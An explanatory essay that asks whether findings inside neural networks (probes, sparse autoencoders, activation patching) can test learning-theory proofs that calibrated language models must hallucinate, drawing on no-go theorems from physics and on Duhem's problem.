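# Can findings inside neural networks confirm or refute proofs about what models must do?

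## Two kinds of result about the same models

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what a program can and cannot learn from examples. Mechanistic interpretability is an experimental field whose researchers try to find out what the parts of trained neural networks compute. Both fields have results on why large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make up facts.

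Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated language model must produce certain kinds of false statements at some minimum rate. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match actual frequencies, just as it rains about 30% of the time when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, and it apologizes instead of naming a sport. The researchers traced the apology to internal activity that pushes the model towards declining such questions.

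Whether the machinery in Claude counts against the proof depends largely on what sort of model the proof covers, whether Claude is a model of that sort, and what people mean to assert about real chatbots when they cite the proof. These questions need answers before we can conclude that it does, because Claude had every opportunity to make something up and didn't, or that it doesn't, because no experiment can count against a proof.

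### Language models and how developers train them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text gives the model's probability for that text, so mathematically a language model is a probability distribution over texts. Kalai and Vempala conclude from this that the same model can be used either to predict what people write or to generate new text, and that success at prediction does not guarantee success at generation. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but a program that writes such sentences from scratch, filling in names and days that fit the pattern, will nearly always write falsehoods.

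Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to give higher probability to the text in a huge corpus. If p is the distribution that the corpus comes from and p̂ is the model's own distribution, pretraining lowers the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from p. The result is a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that no sentence in the corpus is labeled true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language.

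Post-training is any training developers do after that. They may train the base model on sample conversations, or reward it for the answers that human raters prefer. The post-trained model follows instructions and will sometimes reply "I don't know" or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

Language models still guess after post-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot version of DeepSeek-V3, a large model that anyone can download, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement produced by a model.

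Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a text as a chat between a user and an assistant. The model continued with "Pickleball". They describe Haiku in this condition as operating as a base model, which is useful shorthand but not literally right, because it is still the post-trained model, running on text that looks like pretraining text. The same network guesses or abstains depending on whether the question is formatted as a chat, so anyone describing "what Claude does" has to specify the condition.

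### What there is to look at inside

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes between a particular input and its output. The network uses the same weights for a question about Einstein's birthday as for one about Kalai's, but it computes different activations.

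The network does its arithmetic in layers, one after another. Nearly all current language models use a design known as the transformer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in their survey of the field. At each token position the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

new total = old total + what the attention part adds + what the MLP part adds

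Attention moves information between positions, for instance from the name "Einstein" to the end of the question, where the date has to appear. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and often seems to be where the model retrieves facts. Since every component only adds to the total, a researcher can ask what each one contributed.

A network's individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several concepts with no apparent connection. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they must spread concepts across shared neurons. Interpretability researchers have therefore looked for better units and for ways to test what those units do.

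### The tools, with one question about a birthday

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model responds to "When is this person's birthday?", both for people whose birthdays it gets right and for people who barely appear in its training data.

She could start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. She records the activations at one layer for many birthday questions, labels each question by whether the model answered correctly, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier also works on questions it was not trained on, that layer contains information about whether the model will be right. But the model may not use that information, which is why Barez and colleagues class probing on its own as correlational evidence.

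A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁ × item₁ + a₂ × item₂ + …, with nearly all of the a's at zero

The researcher then reads the texts on which an item is active and gives it a name. One item might respond to the names of famous people, another to dates. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The autoencoder alone cannot establish that an item affects what the model does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, therefore treats the autoencoder's output as candidate features that still need validation.

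To find causes, the researcher has to change the model's activations or weights, which is called a causal intervention. In activation patching, she runs the model on the question about Einstein and saves the activations. She then runs it on the same question about an unknown person and overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the output moves towards Einstein's birthday, that place carries information that the model uses to produce the date. Repeating this at other places gives a rough map of where the model carries such information.

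In ablation, a researcher switches a component off by replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model still gives Einstein's date correctly but starts inventing dates for strangers, that would suggest the component takes part in abstaining.

In steering, the researcher adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs. She might strengthen the supposed "famous name" feature during a question about a stranger and see whether the model now gives a date.

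A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that jointly produce some behaviour. A hypothetical circuit for the birthday question might run from the letters of the name to a feature for familiar people, and from there to whatever determines whether the model gives a date or an apology. Lindsey and colleagues studied a real example, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active between the question and the answer "Austin". When they suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

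All these results are mechanistic findings, which concern what the internal parts of a trained network represent or compute. They are nearly always partial. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. A complete account of a network would be far better for testing a theory, but fewer people at the large laboratories are now trying to produce one. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from that long-term aim towards work with more immediate uses in safety, and Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

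### What a learning-theory proof is about

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the mathematical theory of learning they hope for to physics, and interpretability to biology, because they see the two fields as studying one system at different levels of abstraction. The comparison also helps in understanding the theorems, since a learning-theory proof usually involves four objects, all of a different kind from features and circuits.

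- A data source, which is a probability distribution that produces the training examples. The learner never sees the distribution itself, only a finite sample from it.
- A training procedure, which takes the sample and returns a model.
- A class of models that the procedure may return. This can be narrow, such as all networks of a certain size, or it can include every possible model.
- An error rate, which is the probability that the returned model gets something wrong, under a definition of "wrong" that the proof fixes in advance.

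Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that each training document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information such as who ate what for lunch, and that all these factoids are true. It applies to any training algorithm and to any model that defines a probability distribution over texts, transformer or not. The error rate is the probability that the model produces a false factoid when generating text without a prompt. The theorem relates this rate to properties of the data and to how well calibrated the model is.

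OpenAI uses an analogy to explain why such a result would hold for every algorithm. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, no program, however well designed, could learn to predict them for new pets, because nothing in a photograph indicates when the pet was born.

A proof of this kind is an impossibility theorem, meaning that if stated premises hold, some outcome cannot occur or some failure must occur. Kalai and Vempala's premises include nothing about layers, activations or features, so the theorem applies to any model that meets them, whatever circuits it contains. For the same reason, a researcher who finds a circuit still has to argue that it is connected to the theorem.

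### The theorem, the application claim and the explanation claim

People who say that "calibrated models must hallucinate" may be asserting any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The theorem states that if a model is calibrated, and the facts are arbitrary in the required sense, then it hallucinates at or above a certain rate. Mathematicians check this conditional statement by checking the proof, so it could be correct even if no calibrated language model had ever existed.

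An application claim is the empirical claim that a particular model, its data and its training satisfy a theorem's premises. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make one when they argue that pretrained models are calibrated, citing both a mathematical argument about the training objective and measurements on real models. By contrast, they expect a well-aligned post-trained model not to hallucinate and therefore to be poorly calibrated. Such claims can fail in small ways that are easy to miss. The best-known measurement, from GPT-4 before and after post-training, used multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, which concerns the text a model generates.

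An explanation claim goes further, because it is an empirical claim that a model behaves as it does for the reason the theorem identifies. OpenAI makes one when it says that arbitrary facts that are rare in the training text cannot be predicted from patterns and "hence lead to hallucinations". This can be false of a given error even if the theorem is correct and the model meets its premises, because we cannot infer the cause of each error from a minimum error rate. DeepSeek-V3 may have given three wrong birthdays because the date was missing from its training text, which is the case the theory describes. But the text may have contained a wrong date, or the right one may have been there and the model failed to retrieve it. The answers would look the same in each case. Kalai and colleagues allow for other causes in their 2025 paper. When they asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK",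 it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute this to the model being poor at the task, since spelling is not arbitrary.

Writers can easily move from the theorem to the explanation claim without noticing. A review for clinicians, *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, lists several causes of hallucination and adds that hallucinations "are also a consequence of calibrated models", citing Kalai and Vempala's proof. The chatbots that a clinician is likely to use are post-trained. For the proof to account for their errors, someone would have to show that these chatbots are still calibrated in the sense the theorem requires, and that the errors come from arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala claim neither, and they warn in their introduction against reading the result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable.

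## What an impossibility theorem rules out and what can count against it

An impossibility theorem has premises, A₁ to Aₙ, and an outcome, G, that they jointly exclude:

if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then not G

G is often something people want, such as a model that makes up fewer facts than some stated minimum. A theorem that some failure must occur has the same form, with G as the absence of that failure.

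Suppose a researcher tests a model and finds G, which the theorem rules out. If the proof is correct, the model fails at least one premise, so she has refuted the claim that the theorem applies to it. Her finding doesn't refute the theorem, which is only about models that meet all the premises. A model that met every premise and still had G would refute the theorem and reveal a mistake in the proof.

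If she finds the predicted failure instead, that doesn't make the proof any more correct. It also doesn't establish the premises, because a model that violates every one of them may fail in the same way for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that we should not accept a hypothesis as probably true just because it explains everything we have observed, since a rival may explain it too. DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays, for example, fit more than one explanation.

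### Which premise failed

When a model does have G, the researcher can deduce only that at least one of the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ is false. Philosophers call the question of which ones are false the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, gave the example of a dispute about polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from a glass plate at 45° should produce light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also relied on other assumptions, including that the brightness of light at a point depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that brightness depends on potential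 energy instead.

Scientists faced with such a choice don't always guess right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, Adams and Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and the orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

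A learning theorist has one advantage over Wiener, because a proof is supposed to list every premise it uses. But anyone who reports that a real model has G adds further assumptions, such as that the test questions are of the kind the theorem covers or that the grading program marks the answers correctly, and the mistake may be in one of those.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient without dissecting him, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take apart a stopped watch and examine each wheel separately. Interpretability seems to let researchers work more like the watchmaker, because if a premise of the theorem concerns something they can look for in the network, they may be able to check that premise on its own. Duhem thought testing was logically simpler in physiology than in physics, since a physiologist can cut a nerve root and see whether movement is lost,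 much as an interpretability researcher ablates a component. But he added that a physiologist who uses a thermometer is trusting the physics behind it. An interpretability researcher who uses a probe is similarly trusting the probing method.

### What goes into a no-go theorem

Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides such a result into five elements:

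- The goal is whatever the theorem seems to forbid.
- The framework is the setting of the proof, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model.
- The physical assumptions are claims about the world.
- The mathematical structure includes the objects that represent those assumptions and the methods of derivation.
- The background assumptions are well-supported beliefs that play no part in the derivation but may conflict with its result.

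In a no-go result, the consequences of the framework, physical assumptions and mathematical structure contradict the goal or the background assumptions. One can remove the contradiction by giving up the goal, or try to remove it by changing any of the other elements. In a theorem about language models, the physical assumptions would be claims about data and training, and the mathematical structure would include treating a model as a probability distribution over texts.

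Two cases from physics show how hard it can be to tell which element to change.

#### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement. A hidden-variables theory adds facts that fix each result in advance, so the probabilities merely reflect our ignorance of those facts. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what looked like a proof that no such theory could reproduce quantum mechanics.

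One of his premises was that the average of R + S must equal the average of R plus the average of S, even when R and S are quantities that nobody can measure together. In a single hidden state every quantity has one definite value, so its average is that value, and the premise requires the values to add. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, illustrates the problem with an electron's spin. In suitable units, the spin along x is always +1 or −1, and so is the spin along y. Quantum mechanics represents their sum by a quantity whose only possible values are √2 and −√2, about ±1.41, but two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

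The arithmetic is right, but the premise is too strong. If electrons are prepared so that measuring the sum always gives 1.41, measuring x alone gives +1 about 85% of the time and −1 about 15% of the time, which averages 0.707, and the same is true of y. The averages add up to 1.41, although the values for an individual electron never do. Mermin and Schack (2018) explain in *Homer nodded* that averages must add over the whole collection of electrons to keep the established results of quantum mechanics, but there is no reason to require this within each hidden state.

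The philosopher Grete Hermann made this criticism in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variables theory that worked. *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* treats von Neumann's theorem as valid and Bohm's theory as a counterexample to the impossibility people had inferred from it. Yet Dardashti finds that in 1963 the physicists Jauch and Piron still called the proof a "rather decisive answer". John Bell, who did not know of Hermann's work, identified the faulty premise again in 1966. David Mermin wonders in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (2018) whether the people who relied on the proof had ever studied it.

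So Bohm's theory showed that one of the premises had to fail, and Hermann and Bell identified which one in a separate analysis.

More than ninety years after von Neumann's proof, scholars still dispute what it established. Bub thinks it excludes an important class of theories, in which the quantities that quantum mechanics describes have definite values that measurement reveals. Bohm's theory is outside this class. In one of his examples, a particle at rest in a box starts moving when its momentum is measured. Dennis Dieks also defends von Neumann, and notes in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that Bell objected to the conclusion, not the mathematics. Mermin and Schack reply that this defence treats the rule about averages as a mere definition of "R + S". They argue that another of von Neumann's premises already defines it, so the rule is a real claim that a hidden-variables theorist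 can reject. *Hidden Variables* (2024) also takes von Neumann's side.

#### Coleman, Mandula and supersymmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. External symmetries are changes in space and time, such as moving an experiment to another place or rotating it. Internal symmetries exchange kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons, which respond almost identically to the strong nuclear force. In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge external and internal symmetries into one larger symmetry, which they thought might explain why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses.

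In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated conditions, that internal and external symmetries can only exist side by side, without affecting each other. According to Dardashti, this largely ended efforts to combine them. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups of physicists independently found ways to do so, now known as supersymmetry. None of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and none mentioned it in their original papers.

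They had broken an assumption that was not among the five conditions. Coleman and Mandula took for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, a structure in which two operations A and B combine as AB − BA. Supersymmetry uses a graded Lie algebra, which also allows AB + BA. Mathematicians had been writing about graded Lie algebras since the 1950s.

The theorem was still useful afterwards. *Generalization of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem to Higher Dimension* recounts that Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius used most of the theorem's ideas in 1974 to work out which supersymmetries are possible, and found severe restrictions. *A Collection of Exercises in Two-Dimensional Physics, Part 1* describes their result as "exactly analogous" to the original, with an enlarged symmetry of space and time in place of the ordinary one. The example weakens, at least in principle, what I said above in favour of learning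 theory, because a premise can be so familiar that nobody thinks to list it.

#### Dardashti's five lessons

Dardashti draws these conclusions:

1. No-go theorems have a more complex structure than people usually state.
2. The theorem does not indicate which element to give up.
3. It has no unique implication, because scientists differ in which elements they are most willing to abandon.
4. The mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets. Experiments can show that a structure is inadequate, but they can't rule out all the more general ones.
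5. No-go theorems are, at first, best understood as "go theorems", because they show which routes to the goal remain to be explored.

The first four seem hard to dispute after von Neumann and Coleman–Mandula. For the fifth, he also appeals to history, listing several theorems that physicists later circumvented. That list is a little one-sided, since some impossibility results have held up, such as the thermodynamic ban on perpetual-motion machines, which Richard Lipton mentions in his blog post *no go theorems* (2013). Still, physicists continue to find ways around such theorems. *Bell's go theorem* (2026) recovers a principle that Bell's best-known theorem seemed to exclude, by dropping the requirement that a single collection of "elements of reality" serve every combination of measurements. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of recent results, has a table of each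 theorem's main assumptions and the class of models it excludes. It would be good practice to state both when citing a theorem about language models.

### Impossible for whom?

Bell's best-known theorem, from 1964, also shows how the force of a theorem depends on what someone is trying to do. Two particles leave a common source for distant laboratories, where Alice measures one and Bob the other. If each outcome depends only on the local measurement and on information the particles shared at the start, then a certain combination of the correlations between Alice's and Bob's outcomes can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments agree with quantum mechanics.

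Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, considers someone who wants to build an ordinary, non-quantum machine that produces the same statistics. This is easy if the two halves of the machine share some random directions in advance and Alice's half sends Bob's half a single bit after her measurement. The machine then reproduces the quantum statistics for every choice of spin measurement on such a pair. There is time to send the bit because nobody can observe a correlation until someone brings the two results together.

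As a theory of nature this would be absurd, since the particles' behavior would have to be coordinated in a way that misleads us. An engineer has no such objection, because she designed the machine to produce those statistics. She would rule out a design if it needed too many resources, for instance if the number of bits grew exponentially with the number of particles. Cuffaro concludes that results like Bell's become no-go theorems only once we say which question we are asking and which answers would count as plausible.

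Cuffaro imagines a man called Ray who claims that a large black box in an airport hangar is a quantum computer. Ray won't open it, but he will run a calculation on it. If a sceptic can describe a cheap classical machine that would give the same answer, her doubts are reasonable. In a footnote, Cuffaro adds that if the box were open, there would presumably be ways to check whether it held such a machine. Researchers can look inside neural networks, although they can't yet interpret most of what is there.

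A theorem may also rule out G without ruling out a weaker goal. In a 1989 survey quoted in the blog post *what good are impossibility results*, Nancy Lynch observed that most developers of computer systems keep trying after someone proves their aim impossible. She did not think they were necessarily being stubborn, since their goals are somewhat flexible. A proof that no model can answer every question correctly is no reason to stop work on a model that is right often enough for its users, or one that abstains when it doesn't know.

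### Every, some, probably, eventually

Small words in the statement of a theorem determine which observations could conflict with it.

If an impossibility theorem covers every learning algorithm, then any algorithm that does what the theorem rules out, while meeting its other premises, would reveal an error in the proof, but if the theorem covers only one algorithm, a different algorithm's success is irrelevant. Unlike a theorem about all algorithms, a theorem about a specific kind of network also has premises about how the network is built, which someone can check by looking inside it.

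Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A tool that gets the answer right for ten thousand ordinary programs is consistent with this, because the proof shows only that any such tool fails on at least one program. Lipton claims in *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) that very few negative results are meaningful, and that even Turing's "must be viewed with care".

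The order of "every" and "there is" in a theorem also matters. "For every algorithm there is a data source on which it fails" allows a different source for each algorithm, perhaps one that a mathematician constructed to defeat it. "There is a data source on which every algorithm fails" is a stronger claim. We can't infer from either claim what happens on human text unless someone shows that human text resembles the bad source.

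**Certainty or high probability.** Suppose a theorem states that, with probability at least 95% over the random choice of training data, the model's error rate is 10% or more. One model with a lower error rate doesn't contradict the theorem, because it could be an exception. If a researcher trains three models on independent samples, the chance that all three have lower error rates is at most 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, if the theorem's premises hold. Such a result would be strong evidence that a premise is false, but it still wouldn't contradict the theorem.

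Whether an all-or-nothing theorem is more powerful than a statistical one depends on its use. Many physicists have called a three-particle successor to Bell's theorem more powerful than the original, because one run of the experiment can in principle contradict the classical prediction, whereas testing Bell's inequality takes many runs. Cuffaro shows that the ranking reverses for the engineer, because a classical machine can imitate the measurements in the all-or-nothing argument with only n − 2 extra bits for n particles. Finding quantum behaviour that takes too many resources to imitate requires other measurements, for which the predictions are statistical.

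Even if a proof shows that a model's error disappears as the data grow without limit, the model can still have a very high error rate on any data set that exists. A proof that some error remains for every finite data set may also be true but unimportant. For example, if the guaranteed minimum error is 1/n for n training examples, then with a billion examples it is one in a billion, which is too small to notice.

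### Two models with identical outputs

There is a simple argument that interpretability can't bear on many of these theorems at all:

1. The premises and the conclusion mention only the data and the model's outputs, including the probabilities it assigns.
2. If two models give identical outputs for every input, then either both meet the premises or neither does, and the conclusion is true of both or of neither.
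3. Therefore, nothing inside a model makes any difference to whether the theorem applies to it.

Someone could in principle replace a transformer with a gigantic table that lists the same probabilities for every text. The theorem would apply to the table exactly as it applies to the transformer.

This argument is correct for theorems of the kind it describes, but it does not cover theorems with premises about a network's size, weights or training procedure, because two models with identical outputs can differ in all of these. Even where it applies, it is less relevant to actual research than it seems, because nobody has a model's complete outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, far too many to test. Any general claim about what a model outputs is therefore an inference from a tiny sample, and knowledge of the mechanism can improve that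 inference. If a researcher finds a component that changes the model's answers whenever an unusual phrase appears, she has learned about outputs that her tests would almost certainly have missed.

Philosophers of science have a similar debate about rival theories that make all the same predictions. Newton's physics, for example, gives the same results whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin reply that what scientists can observe changes as they develop new instruments, so two theories that nobody can tell apart now may make different predictions about something scientists can measure later.

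That reply is especially good for claims about why a model did something. "The model declined because it didn't recognize the name" and "the model declined because of how the user phrased the question" may both fit every answer so far. But they imply different results if someone changes the activity that represents familiarity with the name, so this causal intervention can test them.

Identical outputs also don't guarantee identical behaviour after more training. Take two tiny models that both double their input. Model A computes w × input, with w = 2. Model B computes u × v × input, with u = 1 and v = 2. Now train each of them on one example, where the input is 1 and the correct output is 3. The standard method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With half the squared error as the measure and a step size of 0.1, the results are:

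- Model A: w goes from 2 to 2.1, so the model now multiplies by 2.1.
- Model B: u goes from 1 to 1.2 and v goes from 2 to 2.1, so the model now multiplies by 2.52.

No test of the original outputs could have distinguished the two models, but someone who looked at the weights could have predicted the difference exactly. The internals may therefore matter to a developer who wants to know whether a premise will still be true after post-training, even when today's outputs settle whether it is true now.

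### How much one finding should change

A mechanistic finding will rarely prove that a premise is false. It can make this more or less probable, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding if the premise holds ÷ probability of the finding if it fails)

Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that a model is calibrated in the sense a theorem requires, which is odds of 4 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). She then finds features in the model that respond to the names of famous people. If 70% of calibrated models have such features, and so do 70% of uncalibrated ones, the ratio of those two rates is 1, so her odds don't change and she should still be 80% sure. The discovery may be solid and interesting, but it isn't evidence about whether the model meets the theorem's calibration premise.

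Next she discovers a component that increases the probability of whichever answer is already ahead. Suppose 5% of calibrated models and 50% of uncalibrated models have one. The finding is then ten times as likely if the calibration premise is false, so her odds that the model is calibrated fall from 4 to 0.4, and she should now be about 29% sure that it is. A colleague who started out 99% sure would still be about 91% sure. To estimate figures like 5% and 50%, someone would have to look for the component in many models whose calibration was already known.

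The same rule shows why the predicted failure is weak evidence that a model meets the premises. Suppose every model that meets them makes things up, and so do 90% of the models that don't. Seeing a model make something up should then raise the researcher's confidence that it meets the premises only from 80% to about 82%.

When an observation conflicts with several premises taken together, Bayes' rule can show how much to lower the probability of each. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to a nineteenth-century puzzle about the Moon, which seemed to be speeding up more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had assumed that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory and this assumption starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. After the observation,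 the theory's probability fell only to 0.897, while the assumption's fell to about 0.003.

The assumption lost more probability than the theory even when it started out more probable. When Dorling started with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption, the theory fell to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.067. This happened because tidal friction could explain the observation, whereas hardly any rival to Newton's theory could. By the same reasoning, if a model achieves what a theorem seemed to forbid, we should suspect the premise whose failure would have made that success likely, even if that premise had looked the safest.

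Not everyone accepts this as a solution to Duhem's problem. Michael Strevens argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian answer begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he offers a different Bayesian answer. Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, surveyed the philosophical answers and agreed with Duhem about the logic. When philosophers or scientists do succeed in blaming a particular premise, they use further information about the premises.

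## How much a finding inside a network establishes

Looking inside a network can supply that further information, but only if the researcher would have seen something different if the premise were false, which isn't guaranteed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The paper lists similar cases in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

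Some kinds of finding are harder to get by accident than others. From weakest to strongest, with what each supports:

1. A probe can read a property from the activations. The information is there in some form.
2. Changing the activations changes the output in the expected way. Whatever the researcher changed can affect the behaviour.
3. A circuit reproduces the behaviour on the inputs tested. Those components are enough to produce it.
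4. An account of the mechanism correctly predicts what the model does on new kinds of input, or after more training. The account has probably captured something general about the model.

### Reading a property from the activations

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

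| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on parts of speech, but the neural network memorizes so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

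Barez and colleagues explain that low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe used the property or a shortcut. It doesn't show that the information is absent.

A control also tests only for the shortcut its designer thought of. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers they focused on did better than their controls. The researcher with the birthday questions might need a similar control. If most of the people whose birthdays her model knows are American, her probe may be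 detecting nationality, and she should make the comparison among Americans only.

Random tags are open to objection too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe got 74.48% of them right, although it was the most selective in other tests in the study. Success on a random task may therefore come partly from the network's activations. Another safeguard is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes such a test with the language model BERT. A probe on the random network still did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, so only a trained network's advantage over that score is evidence of something it learned.

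### Changing the activations

Even a well-controlled probe gives only correlational evidence. Interventions can also mislead, including the simplest one, setting neurons to zero.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 carefully chosen neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The model needed the chosen neurons to be active, but this comparison could not show whether they carried information about particular capitals. Yavuz tested that by replacing their activations with those from other capital questions. The answers hardly changed, and the neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so there was no sign that they carried such information.

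Patching can go wrong even when the output changes exactly as predicted. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. To illustrate the problem they identified, suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers, x and y, and only y affects the rest of the network.

- For the question about Einstein, x = 1 and y = 0.
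- For the question about a stranger, x = −1 and y = 0.

The component doesn't affect the answer, since y is 0 in both runs. If the researcher copies the whole activation from the Einstein run into the stranger run, y remains 0 and the answer doesn't change. If she patches only the diagonal direction, she sets x + y to its Einstein value, 1, and leaves x − y at its stranger value, −1, which gives x = 0 and y = 1. The patch has switched on y, which neither question normally activates, and the answer may move towards Einstein's birthday. She would think she had found where the network represents Einstein, but she would have created a pathway that the network doesn't use for these questions.

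Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model performing indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier researchers had judged one of the model's MLP layers almost irrelevant to this task. Patching a single direction in that layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out. The same mathematics may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

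A larger effect from patching one direction than from patching the whole activation at the same site is therefore a warning sign, but the direction may still be genuine. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Makelov and colleagues accepted one such direction as genuine. They did so because earlier circuit analysis had shown where the model should carry the information, and further experiments on the mechanism gave consistent results.

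Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. They added that an explanation found in this way can still help predict and control a model. This is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it gives less support to claims about how a model works when nobody is intervening on it.

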